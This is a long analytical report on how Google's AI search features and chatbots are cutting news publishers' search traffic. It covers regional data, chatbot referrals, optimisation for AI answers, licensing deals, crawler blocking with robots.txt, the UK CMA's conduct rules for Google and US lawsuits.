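| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% | −30% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% | −29% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% | −25% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% | −24% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% | −19% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% | −15% |
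| Africa | 41% | 46% | +12% |

Whether Africa shows a gain depends on the starting quarter. Search accounted for 51% of African page views in early 2025, so the 46% is a partial recovery. The share rose from 41% to 48% in the second quarter of 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) and then slipped again.

The same relative fall hurts some regions far more than others. The share of page views from publishers' main source fell by 20 percentage points in Central Asia and nine points in North America. North American publishers may lose more income, since advertisers there generally pay more for each reader, but Central Asian publishers had fewer other ways to reach readers.

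### Publishers that report little change

Several large news sites have kept their overall audience. The New York Times had 0.48% more visits in July 2026 than in July 2023, and the BBC had 3% more. The Associated Press, after relaunching its site for consumers, had 28% more visits than in July 2023 but 41% fewer than in July 2024. These figures cover all visits, so search traffic may have fallen while other sources made up the difference.

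Search traffic to Substack, which hosts newsletters by individual writers, nearly quadrupled over the three years, and visits to its pages rose 179% to 95.9 million. Google was evidently still sending many people to some news and comment sites.

In April 2026, executives at Axios, Hearst Newspapers, Consumer Reports and Forbes were "measured" rather than panicked about their referrals, according to Digital Content Next. By July, VandeHei, who runs Axios, was writing of the "total collapse of Google Search traffic" and said that Google had basically stopped sending people to websites. The Chartbeat figure he cites is a 34% fall, which leaves about two-thirds of the visits. He is more convincing when he argues that people who search tend to be worth more to a publisher than visitors from Facebook or X, because they have a specific need.

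The losses have already led some companies to restructure. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

### What would have to happen for 43% to be right

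For the 43% forecast to hold, the decline would have to slow considerably. If search visits fall 40% in the first year after the survey, they can fall only another 5% over the following two years before the total loss passes 43% (0.57 ÷ 0.60 = 0.95). In North America, where the decline has been slower, a publisher that had lost a quarter of its search visits by the third quarter of 2026 would reach a 43% loss in late 2028 if it kept losing about 11% a year.

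A slowdown in the decline is quite possible. If Google extended AI Overviews from roughly 43% of American searches to all of them, and each one still cut clicks by about 38%, total clicks would fall by about another 26% (0.62 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.74). So AI Overviews alone could not keep causing falls of 40% a year. In *Google may buy publishers time*, Buttle (2026) also expects Google to remain an important source of traffic for years.

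The limit no longer applies if people change how they search. Once Google merges AI Overviews with AI Mode, users who get used to asking follow-up questions may click less on every search. Rankings could also change again, and small publishers have less protection against that than large ones.

The forecast fall of 43% looks more likely to be too small than too large, based on evidence up to December 2026. However, this judgement is about total search traffic, whereas the 43% is an average of media leaders' forecasts. The Reuters Institute could test the forecast properly in late 2028 by asking the same people how much search traffic their companies had actually lost and averaging the answers in the same way.

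## Chatbots and AI agents as a route to news

Chatbots send a growing number of readers to news sites, but so far they have replaced very little of the traffic publishers have lost from search. According to Similarweb data reported by Abu-Fadel, generative AI services supplied an average of 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest American news sites in July 2026. That is about 12 million of the sites' combined 3.1 billion monthly visits. Search was bringing the same sites roughly 670 million fewer visits a month than two years earlier, so chatbots had replaced at most about 2% of the loss.

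### How a chatbot finds and cites a story

If the commuter in Leeds asks a chatbot "why are train drivers striking?", the model probably can't answer from its training, which ended before the dispute began, so the chatbot searches the web. It turns the question into one or more queries, sends them to a search index, and gets back a list of pages with short extracts. It may then fetch the full text of a few pages. The model writes an answer from this material and links to some of the pages.

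A regional newspaper can lose its chance of being cited at any of these steps. Its article may be missing from the index or rank too low for the software to fetch it. Even if the chatbot uses the article, it may cite another site that reported the same union statement. According to Digital Content Next, chatbots still rely on traditional search databases. Gideon Grudo, who oversees search at Consumer Reports, expects his team's search work to help with AI answers too.

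The links can also be wrong or missing. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines in March 2025 and concluded that all of them were bad at citing news. The models have changed a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Readers have to click on a traditional search result to get the full story, but a chatbot explains it first. A commuter who has read a chatbot's summary of a strike can then ask whether it will affect buses, which takes less effort than finding the answer in a newspaper's article. TollBit, a marketplace where AI companies pay publishers for access, found in early 2025 that AI search bots produced 95.7% less click-through than traditional Google searches, according to Columbia Journalism Review. That is about four clicks for every 100 that Google would have sent. TollBit benefits if publishers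 decide to charge for access.

### ChatGPT's share of news traffic

Newman's report puts ChatGPT at about 0.02% of news sites' traffic, compared with 7.3% for Google Search and 13.0% for Google Discover. It also gives the ratios as 500 and 1,300 to one. Dividing by 0.02% produces only 365 and 650, but the unrounded share was probably nearer 0.015%:

7.3 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 490

13.0 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 870

(7.3 + 13.0) ÷ 0.015 ≈ 1,350

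The first ratio is therefore right. The second is too high for Discover alone but roughly fits Search and Discover together, which may be what Newman meant.

ChatGPT supplies 0.015% of page views, or 150 in every million. Chartbeat found that page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, although all chatbots together still supplied less than 1% of the total. If ChatGPT's share kept tripling every year, it would take five to six years to reach the 7.3% that Google Search supplied in late 2025.

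Similarweb's 0.4% for July 2026 looks like a huge jump from 0.015%, but the two figures measure different things.

| | 0.02% | 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the traffic | ChatGPT | All generative AI services |
| Share of what | Probably all page views | All visits |
| Sites | Chartbeat's news sites worldwide | The 50 largest US news sites |
| Method | A script on the publisher's pages | Similarweb's estimates |
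| Period | Late 2025 | July 2026 |

The difference between visits and page views accounts for some of the gap. In Chartbeat's network, internal clicks make up about 41% of page views, so 100 page views represent about 59 arrivals. If the 50 American sites are similar, 0.4% of visits is about 0.24% of page views. Leaving out other chatbots explains less of the gap, because ChatGPT supplies 88% of AI referrals, according to *Meta’s AI bots drain publisher pockets with 9 billion Q2 2026 requests* (Cawley, 2026).

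The choice of sites probably matters more. Generative AI supplied 0.2% of visits to The New York Times, 1.1% to The Hill and 1.7% to Reuters. The 0.4% figure is also an average of the sites' shares, so a small site with a high share can raise it as much as a large one can.

Chartbeat may also miss some chatbot clicks. Links in phone apps often open without a referrer, so Chartbeat counts these visits as dark social. If chatbots caused a tenth of the three-point rise in dark social since 2024, they supplied an extra 0.3% of page views, 20 times ChatGPT's measured share. The tenth is a guess, but ChatGPT's true share could easily be several times the measured one.

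Chartbeat also wrote that news sites receive the most page views from AI platforms but the "lowest engagement per individual article". Its own chart doesn't support the second claim. News sites averaged 4.8 page views per article from chatbots between January 2024 and February 2026, well below home and garden sites (10.6) and health sites (8.6) but above lifestyle, business, law and finance sites (3.9 to 4.5). Page views per article also don't measure how long readers stay, and they favor articles that stay useful, since a gardening guide can collect views for two years while a news report can be out of date in a day.

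### How many people use chatbots for news

The *Digital News Report 2026* (Reuters Institute, 2026) is based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. The share who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10%. Only 1% called AI their main source of news.

The question was about standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so reading an AI Overview on Google's results page shouldn't count. The 10% figure also doesn't measure how much news people get this way, since someone who asked one question in the week counts the same as someone who asked fifty.

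Most of the growth in chatbot use for news came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America, and from Southern and Eastern Europe, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Press Gazette noted that this use is not rising in the UK and the US. That makes it harder to blame chatbots for the steep fall in American search traffic. However, people may be asking chatbots practical questions that used to lead them to a newspaper's guides, without thinking of those questions as news.

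In the youngest age group, 17% of people use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. Use is also higher among people who follow the news closely, at 18% of those the institute classes as "news lovers" and 7% of people who get news once a day. Publishers may therefore lose visits first from some of their keenest readers.

Across 45 markets, 42% of users asked a chatbot a follow-up question, the most common use. Users also got the latest news (35%), had a chatbot summarise it (34%) and asked whether a source was reliable (33%). Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

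In 27 markets, the institute also asked people who use chatbots for news how often they click through to the original source. Those who answered "always" or "often" made up 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% for search and 17% for social media. The chatbot figure is low mostly because only 9% of respondents in these markets use chatbots for news. Among those users, a little under half (4 ÷ 9 ≈ 44%) said they always or often click through. By contrast, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

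Both figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how often they check sources. In the institute's survey, people who regularly click through from search outnumber those who regularly click through from chatbots by about five to one. In Chartbeat's data, Google Search sends about 500 times as many page views as ChatGPT. Part of the difference between these ratios must come from people searching far more often than they ask a chatbot about news, and part from clicks that Chartbeat can't trace. Exaggeration could explain much of the rest.

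People who do click from chatbots have somewhat different reasons from those who click from search or social media. Wanting more detail is still the most common reason, but only 51% give it, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media. Chatbot users are more likely to want to verify the news or find out more about its source. Newspapers may find it hard to keep these readers if they only want to check a fact.

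### How newsrooms try to get cited

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means shaping pages so that AI answers cite them. The Reuters Institute article *Life after SEO* (October 2026) draws on the experience of Axios, the Guardian and The Athletic. It found no settled method for appearing in AI answers, as Abu-Fadel reports. Ezra Eeman, who directs AI work at the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, has seen "countless playbooks" that contradict each other.

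A newsroom usually starts by choosing test prompts. The Leeds newspaper might list 50 questions its readers might ask, such as "are the trains running on Thursday?" and "which Leeds schools are closing?". Axios similarly tests likely user questions. Publishers have little data on what people ask chatbots, which Shelby Blackley, who runs search at The Athletic, calls "actually annoying". Choosing the prompts therefore involves a lot of guesswork.

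Analytics companies have begun to supply some of the missing data. In May 2026, Microsoft released a feature in Clarity, its tool for website owners, that lists which of a site's pages appear in AI answers, how often, and which queries retrieved them, according to Abu-Fadel. An editor can then replace some of the invented questions with these real queries.

Next, the newsroom runs the prompts through several chatbots and counts how often each answer cites its journalism. It has to repeat every prompt because the same question can produce different answers and citations. In *AI Visibility Rankings Aren't Stable*, Southern (2026) reports research in which a single measurement of a brand's ranking was mostly noise.

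Basic statistics gives an idea of how many repeats a newsroom needs. If a chatbot cites the newspaper in a proportion p of its answers, and an editor asks the question n times, the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a chatbot cites a newspaper in 30% of its answers to a question, an editor who asks it 20 times could easily see a rate anywhere from 10% to 50%, a margin of 20 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 320 attempts, for one question on one chatbot. Chatbots also change over time. Eeman says that Wikipedia was once the source they cited most, followed later by Reddit and YouTube, and that the pattern differs between platforms. A rise in a newspaper's citations may therefore reflect better articles or a change made by the chatbot's developer.

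The newsroom then changes its pages. It might put the strike dates in the first sentence, use readers' questions as subheadings, and break a long report into short sections that make sense on their own. Ben Berkowitz, who oversees AI in Axios's newsroom, describes the company's terse house style, Smart Brevity, as "incredibly LLM-friendly" (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind chatbots). He may be right, but a high citation count for Axios would be weak evidence, because it could also come from the company's reputation or its deal with OpenAI. Under that deal, Axios's journalism appears in ChatGPT with attribution and links, according to *LLM citation mastery* (Brooker, 2026).

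A fairer test would take 40 similar explainers, rewrite 20 chosen at random, and compare how citations to the two groups change over the same weeks. Any changes in the chatbots would then affect both groups.

Finally, the newsroom has to allow retrieval crawlers, which find pages for the answers people are reading now. A site that blocks them is less likely to appear in those answers. Retrieval crawlers are separate from the crawlers that collect text to train future models. Eeman suggests that publishers protect their premium journalism and leave their free articles open.

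Newsrooms disagree about how much effort to put into generative engine optimisation (GEO). Axios's publisher, Nicholas Johnston, told Brooker that SEO is "not the answer anymore". Jessie Willms of the Guardian thinks newsrooms should get the basics of SEO right before worrying about GEO. According to Google's documentation, AI Overviews and AI Mode require no optimisation beyond ordinary SEO, which supports Willms's view for those two products. Search also still sends hundreds of times as many readers as ChatGPT, so Willms has the better case for most publishers.

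Citations could still have some value without clicks. Eeman argues that they build recognition, and that a publisher could tell an AI company, "We are in 80% of answers." This might help in a negotiation over payment, but it doesn't fund reporting in the meantime. Small outlets may have the most to gain, since chatbots have few other sources on local stories such as a planning dispute in Leeds.

### AI agents as readers

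Three-quarters of the media leaders in Newman's survey expected agentic tools to have a large or very large impact on the industry. A commuter, for example, might tell an agent to check for strike news at six every morning and send a three-line summary. The agent could fetch ten news pages a day, and the commuter might never open any of them.

Whether those ten fetches appear in a newspaper's traffic figures depends on how the agent loads pages and how the newspaper measures traffic. The newspaper's server logs every request for a page, but Chartbeat counts a page view only when its script runs, which normally requires a browser. A simple agent requests the page's text and ignores the scripts, so Chartbeat records nothing. Other agents operate a real browser, clicking and scrolling as a person would, so they can run the script and add ten page views unless the analytics company recognises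 and removes them.

A browser usually loads a page's ads separately, using instructions in the article's code. An agent that takes only the text never requests the ads, so the newspaper earns nothing from them but still pays for the server. An agent with a real browser may load the ads, and the advertiser may pay for them even though nobody looks at them.

Advertising agencies report that their retargeting pools, the lists of past visitors they want to reach again, are filling with non-human visitors, according to Rijo (2026) in *Half of web requests are bots as agency CPMs climb 20%*. Time magazine, by contrast, sells ads meant for AI crawlers, placing them inside plain-text versions of its pages, as Abu-Fadel reports. It is hard to know what such an ad is worth. The crawler can't buy anything, so the advertiser presumably hopes the message will appear in an AI answer that somebody reads.

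Estimates of automated traffic in 2026 vary widely. Rijo reports that bots and AI agents make more than half of all web requests. That figure includes bots of every kind, and a request can be for a single file, so it doesn't mean that half of a newspaper's readers are machines. Benjamin (2026), in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic*, cites data from the technology company 51Degrees showing that AI bot visits rose by more than 60% in a year. Rijo (2026), in *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*, gives a lower figure of one AI crawler visit for every 31 human visits, or about 3% of the two combined.

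The share of visits attributed to AI bots depends heavily on which bots are counted. 51Degrees examined three billion visits in the year to 29 May 2026, to sites in retail, finance, telecoms and other industries as well as media. According to Brooker (2026), in *Amazon and Meta AI bots account for most website visits*, the 51Degrees list of 72 AI-related bots includes AhrefsBot, which serves a marketing database, and BingBot, which builds Microsoft's ordinary search index. AhrefsBot made up 2.3% of all visits and BingBot 1.3%. Without them, the AI share falls from 13% to about 9%.

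Very little of this traffic looks like agents gathering news for someone. Amazon's and Meta's crawlers accounted for 63% of the AI bots' sessions, and Amazon's tends to collect pages in bulk. OpenAI's search bot made about 129,000 of the roughly 17 million sessions by all 72 bots on 29 May, or less than 1%. But the count could miss many agents that use an ordinary browser, because a website can easily mistake them for people.

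## Payment, blocking and regulation

AI companies use news articles to train models and answer questions, but send few readers back. A publisher can give them free access, block them, sell them a licence, sue them, or ask a regulator to act. Many publishers combine these. People Inc., which owns People and many other magazines, thinks blocking AI crawlers is necessary, partly because it can push AI companies to pay for a licence.

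| Choice | Possible gain | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Citations and some clicks | No payment, and answers that replace visits |
| Block | A stronger position in a negotiation | Fewer citations and clicks, while rivals' articles supply the answer |
| License | Income, and sometimes links | A price agreed before anyone knows what the articles are worth |
| Sue | Damages, or a precedent that raises the price of licences | Legal fees, years of waiting, and a precedent that lowers it |
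| Go to a regulator | Rules that protect small publishers too | Slow progress and no guarantee of payment |

An AI company has little reason to buy a licence for articles it can take for free, so the price of a licence depends on how well blocking works and on what courts and regulators decide.

### What publishers expect to earn

Newman's survey also asked media leaders how much income they expected from AI licensing in three years. About half (49%) expected a minor contribution, 20% a significant one and 20% none, while 11% didn't know.

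Size and language probably explain much of the difference. A single contract with a large English-language publisher gives an AI company a huge archive and a constant supply of new reporting, so these publishers have the best reason to be optimistic. Local newspapers, public broadcasters and publishers in small countries are more likely to expect no payment. An AI company gains less from each of them, and public broadcasters often have a duty to make their work freely available.

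The biggest known deals suggest that licensing income will probably be minor. When News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, its own newspaper, The Wall Street Journal, valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years, including credits for using OpenAI's technology. That is about $50 million a year, well under 1% of News Corp's revenue. The Journal also reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20–25 million a year, just under 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. Licensing adds more to profit than these shares imply, because the publisher has already paid for the journalism. But the fifth of respondents who expect significant income would need much better terms or many more buyers to get it.

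Suppose a smaller publisher, such as the Leeds newspaper, gets 100,000 search visits a month and earns $15 in advertising from every 1,000. Those visits bring in $1,500 a month, and a 43% fall would remove $645. A licence worth $645 a month would replace the lost advertising income, but not the subscriptions that some of those visitors would have bought.

### The main kinds of deal

A training licence lets an AI company use a publisher's archive to develop its models, usually for a fixed fee. The publisher knows what it will earn but can't remove its articles from a model after training. Amazon's contract with The New York Times covers training and the display of summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa.

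Display deals cover publishers' content that appears in AI answers. The Washington Post's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets ChatGPT show summaries and quotations with links to the original articles. Abu-Fadel reports that Google now has a News AI licensing pilot with about 400 publishers, including the Post, CNN, Axios and the Financial Times.

Some AI companies share revenue instead. When Perplexity launched its Comet Plus subscription in August 2025 at $5 a month, it promised publishers 80% of the revenue. With a million subscribers, publishers would divide $4 million a month, and a newspaper responsible for one ten-thousandth of the use would get $400 a month. Publishers share the risk that the product fails, and they have to trust the AI company's account of whose articles people used.

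Payment per use can mean payment each time a crawler fetches a page or each time an AI answer uses it. The network company Cloudflare offers a version of payment per fetch, in which a crawler that requests a page without paying receives the web's standard "payment required" code instead of the article. The two methods can require very different prices. Each search visit earns the Leeds newspaper 1.5 cents, so if a crawler fetched a page once for every lost reader, a price of 1.5 cents per fetch would make up for the lost advertising. If the AI company stored the page and used it to answer 200 people, the single fetch would have to cost $3.

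Payment per answer avoids this problem, but only the AI company can see how many answers used the article. *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google is testing payments when a publisher's work "significantly contributes" to some AI answers. Earlier in the year, Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it was inherently difficult to determine which sources made a "significant contribution" to an answer. The CMA agreed that this was technically hard and dropped the phrase from its guidance. A publisher in the payment test should therefore ask how Google decides whether its work contributed significantly.

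Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is meant to spare publishers from negotiating contracts one at a time. Backers including Reddit and People Inc. launched it in September 2025. A publisher puts its terms in a machine-readable file and links to it from its crawler instructions. The terms can allow free use, require credit, or charge by subscription, per fetch or per answer. A collective can also negotiate on behalf of many publishers, much as music societies do for songwriters. This could help newspapers too small for OpenAI or Google to approach. But RSL doesn't force anyone to pay, and at its launch no big AI developer had announced that it would pay through the system.

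### How blocking works

The usual way to block a crawler is a text file called robots.txt, which a site keeps at a standard address. Crawlers are supposed to read it before they fetch anything else. A newspaper that wanted to keep its articles out of OpenAI's training data but remain in ChatGPT's search results could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

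GPTBot is OpenAI's training crawler, OAI-SearchBot is its retrieval crawler, and the slash means the whole site. A publisher that blocks only the training crawler loses few readers in the short run, because links to its site can still appear in ChatGPT's answers.

The file is only a request, and a crawler can ignore it. A publisher can also have its server block particular crawlers, or pay a company such as Cloudflare to do this. Blocking works well against crawlers that identify themselves, but much less well against those that pretend to be ordinary browsers. Neither method removes copies an AI company already has, or copies of an article on other sites.

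Google was harder to block because one crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews. A newspaper that blocked Googlebot would eventually disappear from both. Google offered an instruction that kept a page's text out of AI Overviews, but using it also removed the description under the page's ordinary search link. That description gives people a reason to click.

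A separate setting, Google-Extended, covers only Google's AI products outside search, such as the Gemini chatbot, so a publisher could turn it off and still find its reporting summarised at the top of Google's search results.

### Google's AI opt-out

Google announced in March 2026 that it was developing a way for sites to opt out of its AI search features while staying in ordinary results. By July it was testing the control in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, according to MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* (2026). Google made the control available worldwide on 31 August.

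The control removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI-powered parts of Google Discover together, so a publisher cannot opt out of only one (Wilson-Beales, 2026, *Should Publishers Block Google’s AI From Using Their Content?*). A publisher might be happy to lose its links in AI Mode, where few people click, but reluctant to risk traffic from Discover, which sends many news sites more readers than search does.

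Google has also made opting out riskier by placing Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews. *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) warns that sites that opt out may lose their place in Top Stories, one of the main ways that people searching for news reach newspapers.

The Leeds newspaper can estimate what each choice would cost. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI summaries received about 8% of all clicks. If the newspaper's share were the same, opting out of AI summaries would put 8,000 of its 100,000 monthly search visits at risk, worth $120 in advertising. Blocking Googlebot would put the full $1,500 at risk. Opting out could cost less than $120 because some readers would click on an ordinary result instead. But it wouldn't recover the visits lost to summaries based on other sites.

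Publishers couldn't do this calculation with their own figures for most of 2026, because Google showed them how often their pages appeared in AI features but not how many clicks resulted. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Chris Dicker, whose company owns the review site Trusted Reviews, as saying, "Everyone is holding off." Google began to supply click figures in early December.

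A publisher that opts out may also lose the chance of a licence. Tobitt (2026) wrote in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they leave AI Overviews. Google can fairly say that it shouldn't have to pay for articles it isn't allowed to use. But if one offer covers both licensing and AI search, a publisher can't use the opt-out as leverage by withdrawing from AI search and then negotiating a price for returning.

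### The UK's rules for Google

The British regulator, the CMA, has gone furthest. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, a legal category for firms with lasting power over a digital market. This lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that Google broke competition law. It imposed its first set of rules on 3 June 2026 and explains them in *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

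The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their articles from both training and grounding. Grounding means giving a model retrieved pages to base an answer on, as an AI Overview does. Google must also credit sources clearly, give users a clear way to reach them, and show publishers how people engage with their work in AI search features. It may not demote a site in ordinary results for opting out. Most of these duties took effect after six months, on 3 December 2026. Controls for individual pages follow on 3 March 2027.

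Page-level control should make opting out much more practical. The Leeds newspaper could withhold its guide to train refunds, which a summary can easily replace, and leave its match reports available. Google objected that page-level control would require costly repeated crawling, but the CMA had seen no evidence of that. Google later accepted that the controls were feasible.

Publishers wanted several things that they didn't get:

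- Many asked for separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The CMA thought these would add too much complexity.
- Many wanted Google to use different crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block one and see what it was collecting. The CMA considered this comparably effective but less proportionate than improving the controls.
- Google can still use articles that appear in open-source datasets, even if the publisher has opted out. Publishers called this a way around their choice.
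- Google doesn't have to remove articles from models that it trained before a publisher opted out.

The rules also don't require Google to pay publishers. Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are now so prominent that they couldn't realistically leave them, and asked it to speed up work on fair payment terms. The regulator says it will bring forward further measures "if needed", but expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations. Publishers have some reason to doubt that, because they have been slow to opt out, although they have had click data for only a few days.

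Google argued that the rules could restrict it more heavily than rival AI companies. It also warned of "free-riding", where a publisher accepts links from AI answers but withholds its articles from the training that makes those answers possible. Google has a point that good answers depend on trained models, but they also depend on reporting that others paid for. For products outside search, the CMA did not require separate choices about training and grounding.

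The duties cover AI output shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. Elsewhere, Google offers the opt-out voluntarily. The CMA therefore extended its ban on retaliation to stop Google from, for example, demoting a British newspaper in American results for opting out in the UK. On 17 June, the CMA imposed a second requirement, the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), which obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features.

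### The European investigation

The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google had broken EU competition law by using online content for AI. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search. The CMA was still monitoring the case in June 2026.

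Google's worldwide opt-out puts it in a better position than when the investigation began to answer the complaint that publishers couldn't refuse the use of their articles. The opt-out doesn't settle whether Google's conduct before August 2026 was lawful, or whether Google owes publishers anything for articles they leave available. A European finding against Google could therefore help publishers get paid in a way the British rules so far do not.

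### Lawsuits in the United States

American publishers have had less success with competition law. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge dismissed a suit by two small news publishers, who alleged that Google had a monopoly over search and had become "America's largest news publisher". One of the plaintiffs, Andrew Bagley, complained that Google used its AI and search tools to take advantage of reporting that others had paid for.

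On 30 September, Judge Amit Mehta dismissed similar cases by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone and Variety. They argued that Google used its dominance in search to force them to supply articles for AI Overviews, because they would risk losing search traffic if they refused. Google replied that it had no duty to index their work on their preferred terms.

The publishers had to show that Google had agreed to exchange search traffic for their content. Abu-Fadel reports that Mehta found they had shown only an expectation of traffic, and wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement". People in the news business have described search as an exchange for two decades, but Google never promised to send a certain number of visits. Mehta was "not unsympathetic" to publishers, but said that antitrust law could not replace lawmakers' power to deal with economic harm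 from innovation.

Chegg and Penske can appeal. The ruling also leaves open whether Google's use of articles infringes copyright. An antitrust plaintiff has to show harm to competition, while a copyright plaintiff has to show that someone used protected work without permission and without a defence such as fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed copying.

A recent copyright ruling has given publishers more encouragement. A federal appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters's win against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing product. A newspaper could argue that an AI answer competes with its article in much the same way. But Ross's product was a legal search tool that, unlike a chatbot, did not write answers, so another court could treat a news case differently. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright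 infringement in December 2023, and a precedent from such a case could affect the price of every later licence.

### Google's defence

Google denies that it is depriving websites of visitors. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, told the BBC that "the web is thriving", and the company says total clicks from search have been fairly stable.

Google has also tried to make its AI answers send more people to other websites. *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company announced more links within the text of answers and previews of the linked sites. Its Preferred Sources feature lets people choose publishers they want to see more often, and Google says use of the feature has grown sevenfold this year. A regional newspaper with loyal readers could benefit from that, but the starting point is unknown, so use may still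 be low.

David Buttle, founder of SPUR, a publishers' coalition on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send just enough traffic to keep publishers in its AI products without having to offer them something else in return. This is his interpretation of Google's motives, and Google could have made the same changes to improve its answers. Either way, the changes give publishers more reason to stay in, because they would lose more clicks by opting out.

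### The publishers that considered leaving

Reuters, Reddit, The Economist, Politico, People Inc. and USA Today were reconsidering their relationship with Google in July 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. Search Engine Roundtable's *Large Publishers Strongly Considering Blocking Google Search Completely* (2026) made it sound as if the companies were close to a decision. PPC Land described them as evaluating "how, or even if," they would continue to work with Google, which could also mean asking for better terms.

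People Inc.'s chief executive, Neil Vogel, told investors in August that the company would not block Google's crawlers because it didn't want to lose the referrals, according to Digiday's *People Inc. CEO*. Reuters said it was continuously evaluating the economic trade-off. The Economist had not tested the AI opt-out, a much smaller step than blocking the crawlers, when Josh Muncke, who runs its generative AI work, discussed the subject in the autumn.

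Digiday found that publishers with large subscription businesses were more willing to think about blocking Google. One head of SEO called the prospect "quite a liberating idea". Most publishers, though, would lose far more than Google if they blocked it on their own, because Google could show a rival's article on the same subject instead. A boycott by many publishers would put more pressure on Google, but competition law may prevent them from organising one.

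Publishers have less to lose by blocking Google as their search traffic falls. Vogel says Google Search supplied about 65% of People Inc.'s traffic around 2022 and less than 30% three years later. If a publisher gets 28% of its visits from Google and those visits fall by 43% while the rest hold steady, Google's share drops to about 18% (16 ÷ 88). The publisher would then lose that 18% by blocking Google, compared with about 65% for People Inc. around 2022.

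## What publishers plan to produce more and less of

Most media leaders in the Reuters Institute's survey wanted to produce more journalism that AI can't produce and less that it can easily restate. For example, if a Leeds newspaper publishes a guide to train refunds, a chatbot can give the same steps in a few lines, drawing on any of a dozen similar guides. But a chatbot can't report from a picket line or persuade a train driver to hand over an unpublished safety report.

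The net scores (the percentage planning more minus the percentage planning less) fit this reasoning:

| Type of content | Net score |
|---|---|
| Original investigations and on-the-ground reporting | +91 |
| Analysis and explanation | +82 |
| Live events and other community-building | +75 |
| Human stories | +72 |
| Fact-checking and verification | +63 |
| Opinion and commentary | +55 |
| Evergreen content | −32 |
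| General news | −38 |
| Service journalism | −42 |

Service journalism means practical help, such as the refund guide. Evergreen content stays useful for months or years, like a travel guide. The score of +91 for original reporting means that fewer than 5% wanted less of it. Opinion could have been much more divided on the categories with negative scores. For example, up to 29% could have wanted more service journalism.

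Martin Schori, head of AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, wants journalism that "can't easily be summarised in the three bullet points". Most of the executives accepted that distinctive journalism might reach fewer people. It still has to be found to earn money, and Stefan Ottlitz, then the outgoing chief executive of Der Spiegel, stressed that publishers also need to work out how people who get answers by voice or chat will find news, and why they would return to it.

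A large majority of the leaders also wanted to produce more video and more audio, while overall they planned slightly less text. Newman gives the video figure as a net score of +79 in one place and as 79% of respondents in another, and does the same with 71 for audio. Both versions can be right only if nobody planned to produce less.

| Platform or channel | Net score for planned effort |
|---|---|
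| YouTube | +74 |
| AI chatbots | +61 |
| TikTok | +56 |
| Instagram | +41 |
| LinkedIn | +40 |
| Google Discover | +19 |
| Substack | +8 |
| Bluesky | −11 |
| Facebook | −23 |
| Traditional Google SEO | −25 |
| X | −52 |

The leaders planned more work on chatbots and less on SEO, even though Google Search was sending news sites about 500 times as many readers as ChatGPT. This may still be reasonable, because a newspaper with ten people on SEO and nobody on chatbots could move one person to chatbots and still put most of its effort into search.

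### What original reporting protects

The main finding of an investigation often fits in one sentence. Suppose the Leeds newspaper spends three months establishing that a train company hid safety reports. Rival sites can repeat the finding within an hour, and an AI Overview can then show it to anyone who searches. Many of the best scoops would fail Schori's test of the three bullet points.

Original reporting still has some protection in search. At Define Media Group's brands, search traffic to breaking news has held up much better than traffic to evergreen articles, probably in part because Google shows fewer AI summaries on hard news, which it could change at any time.

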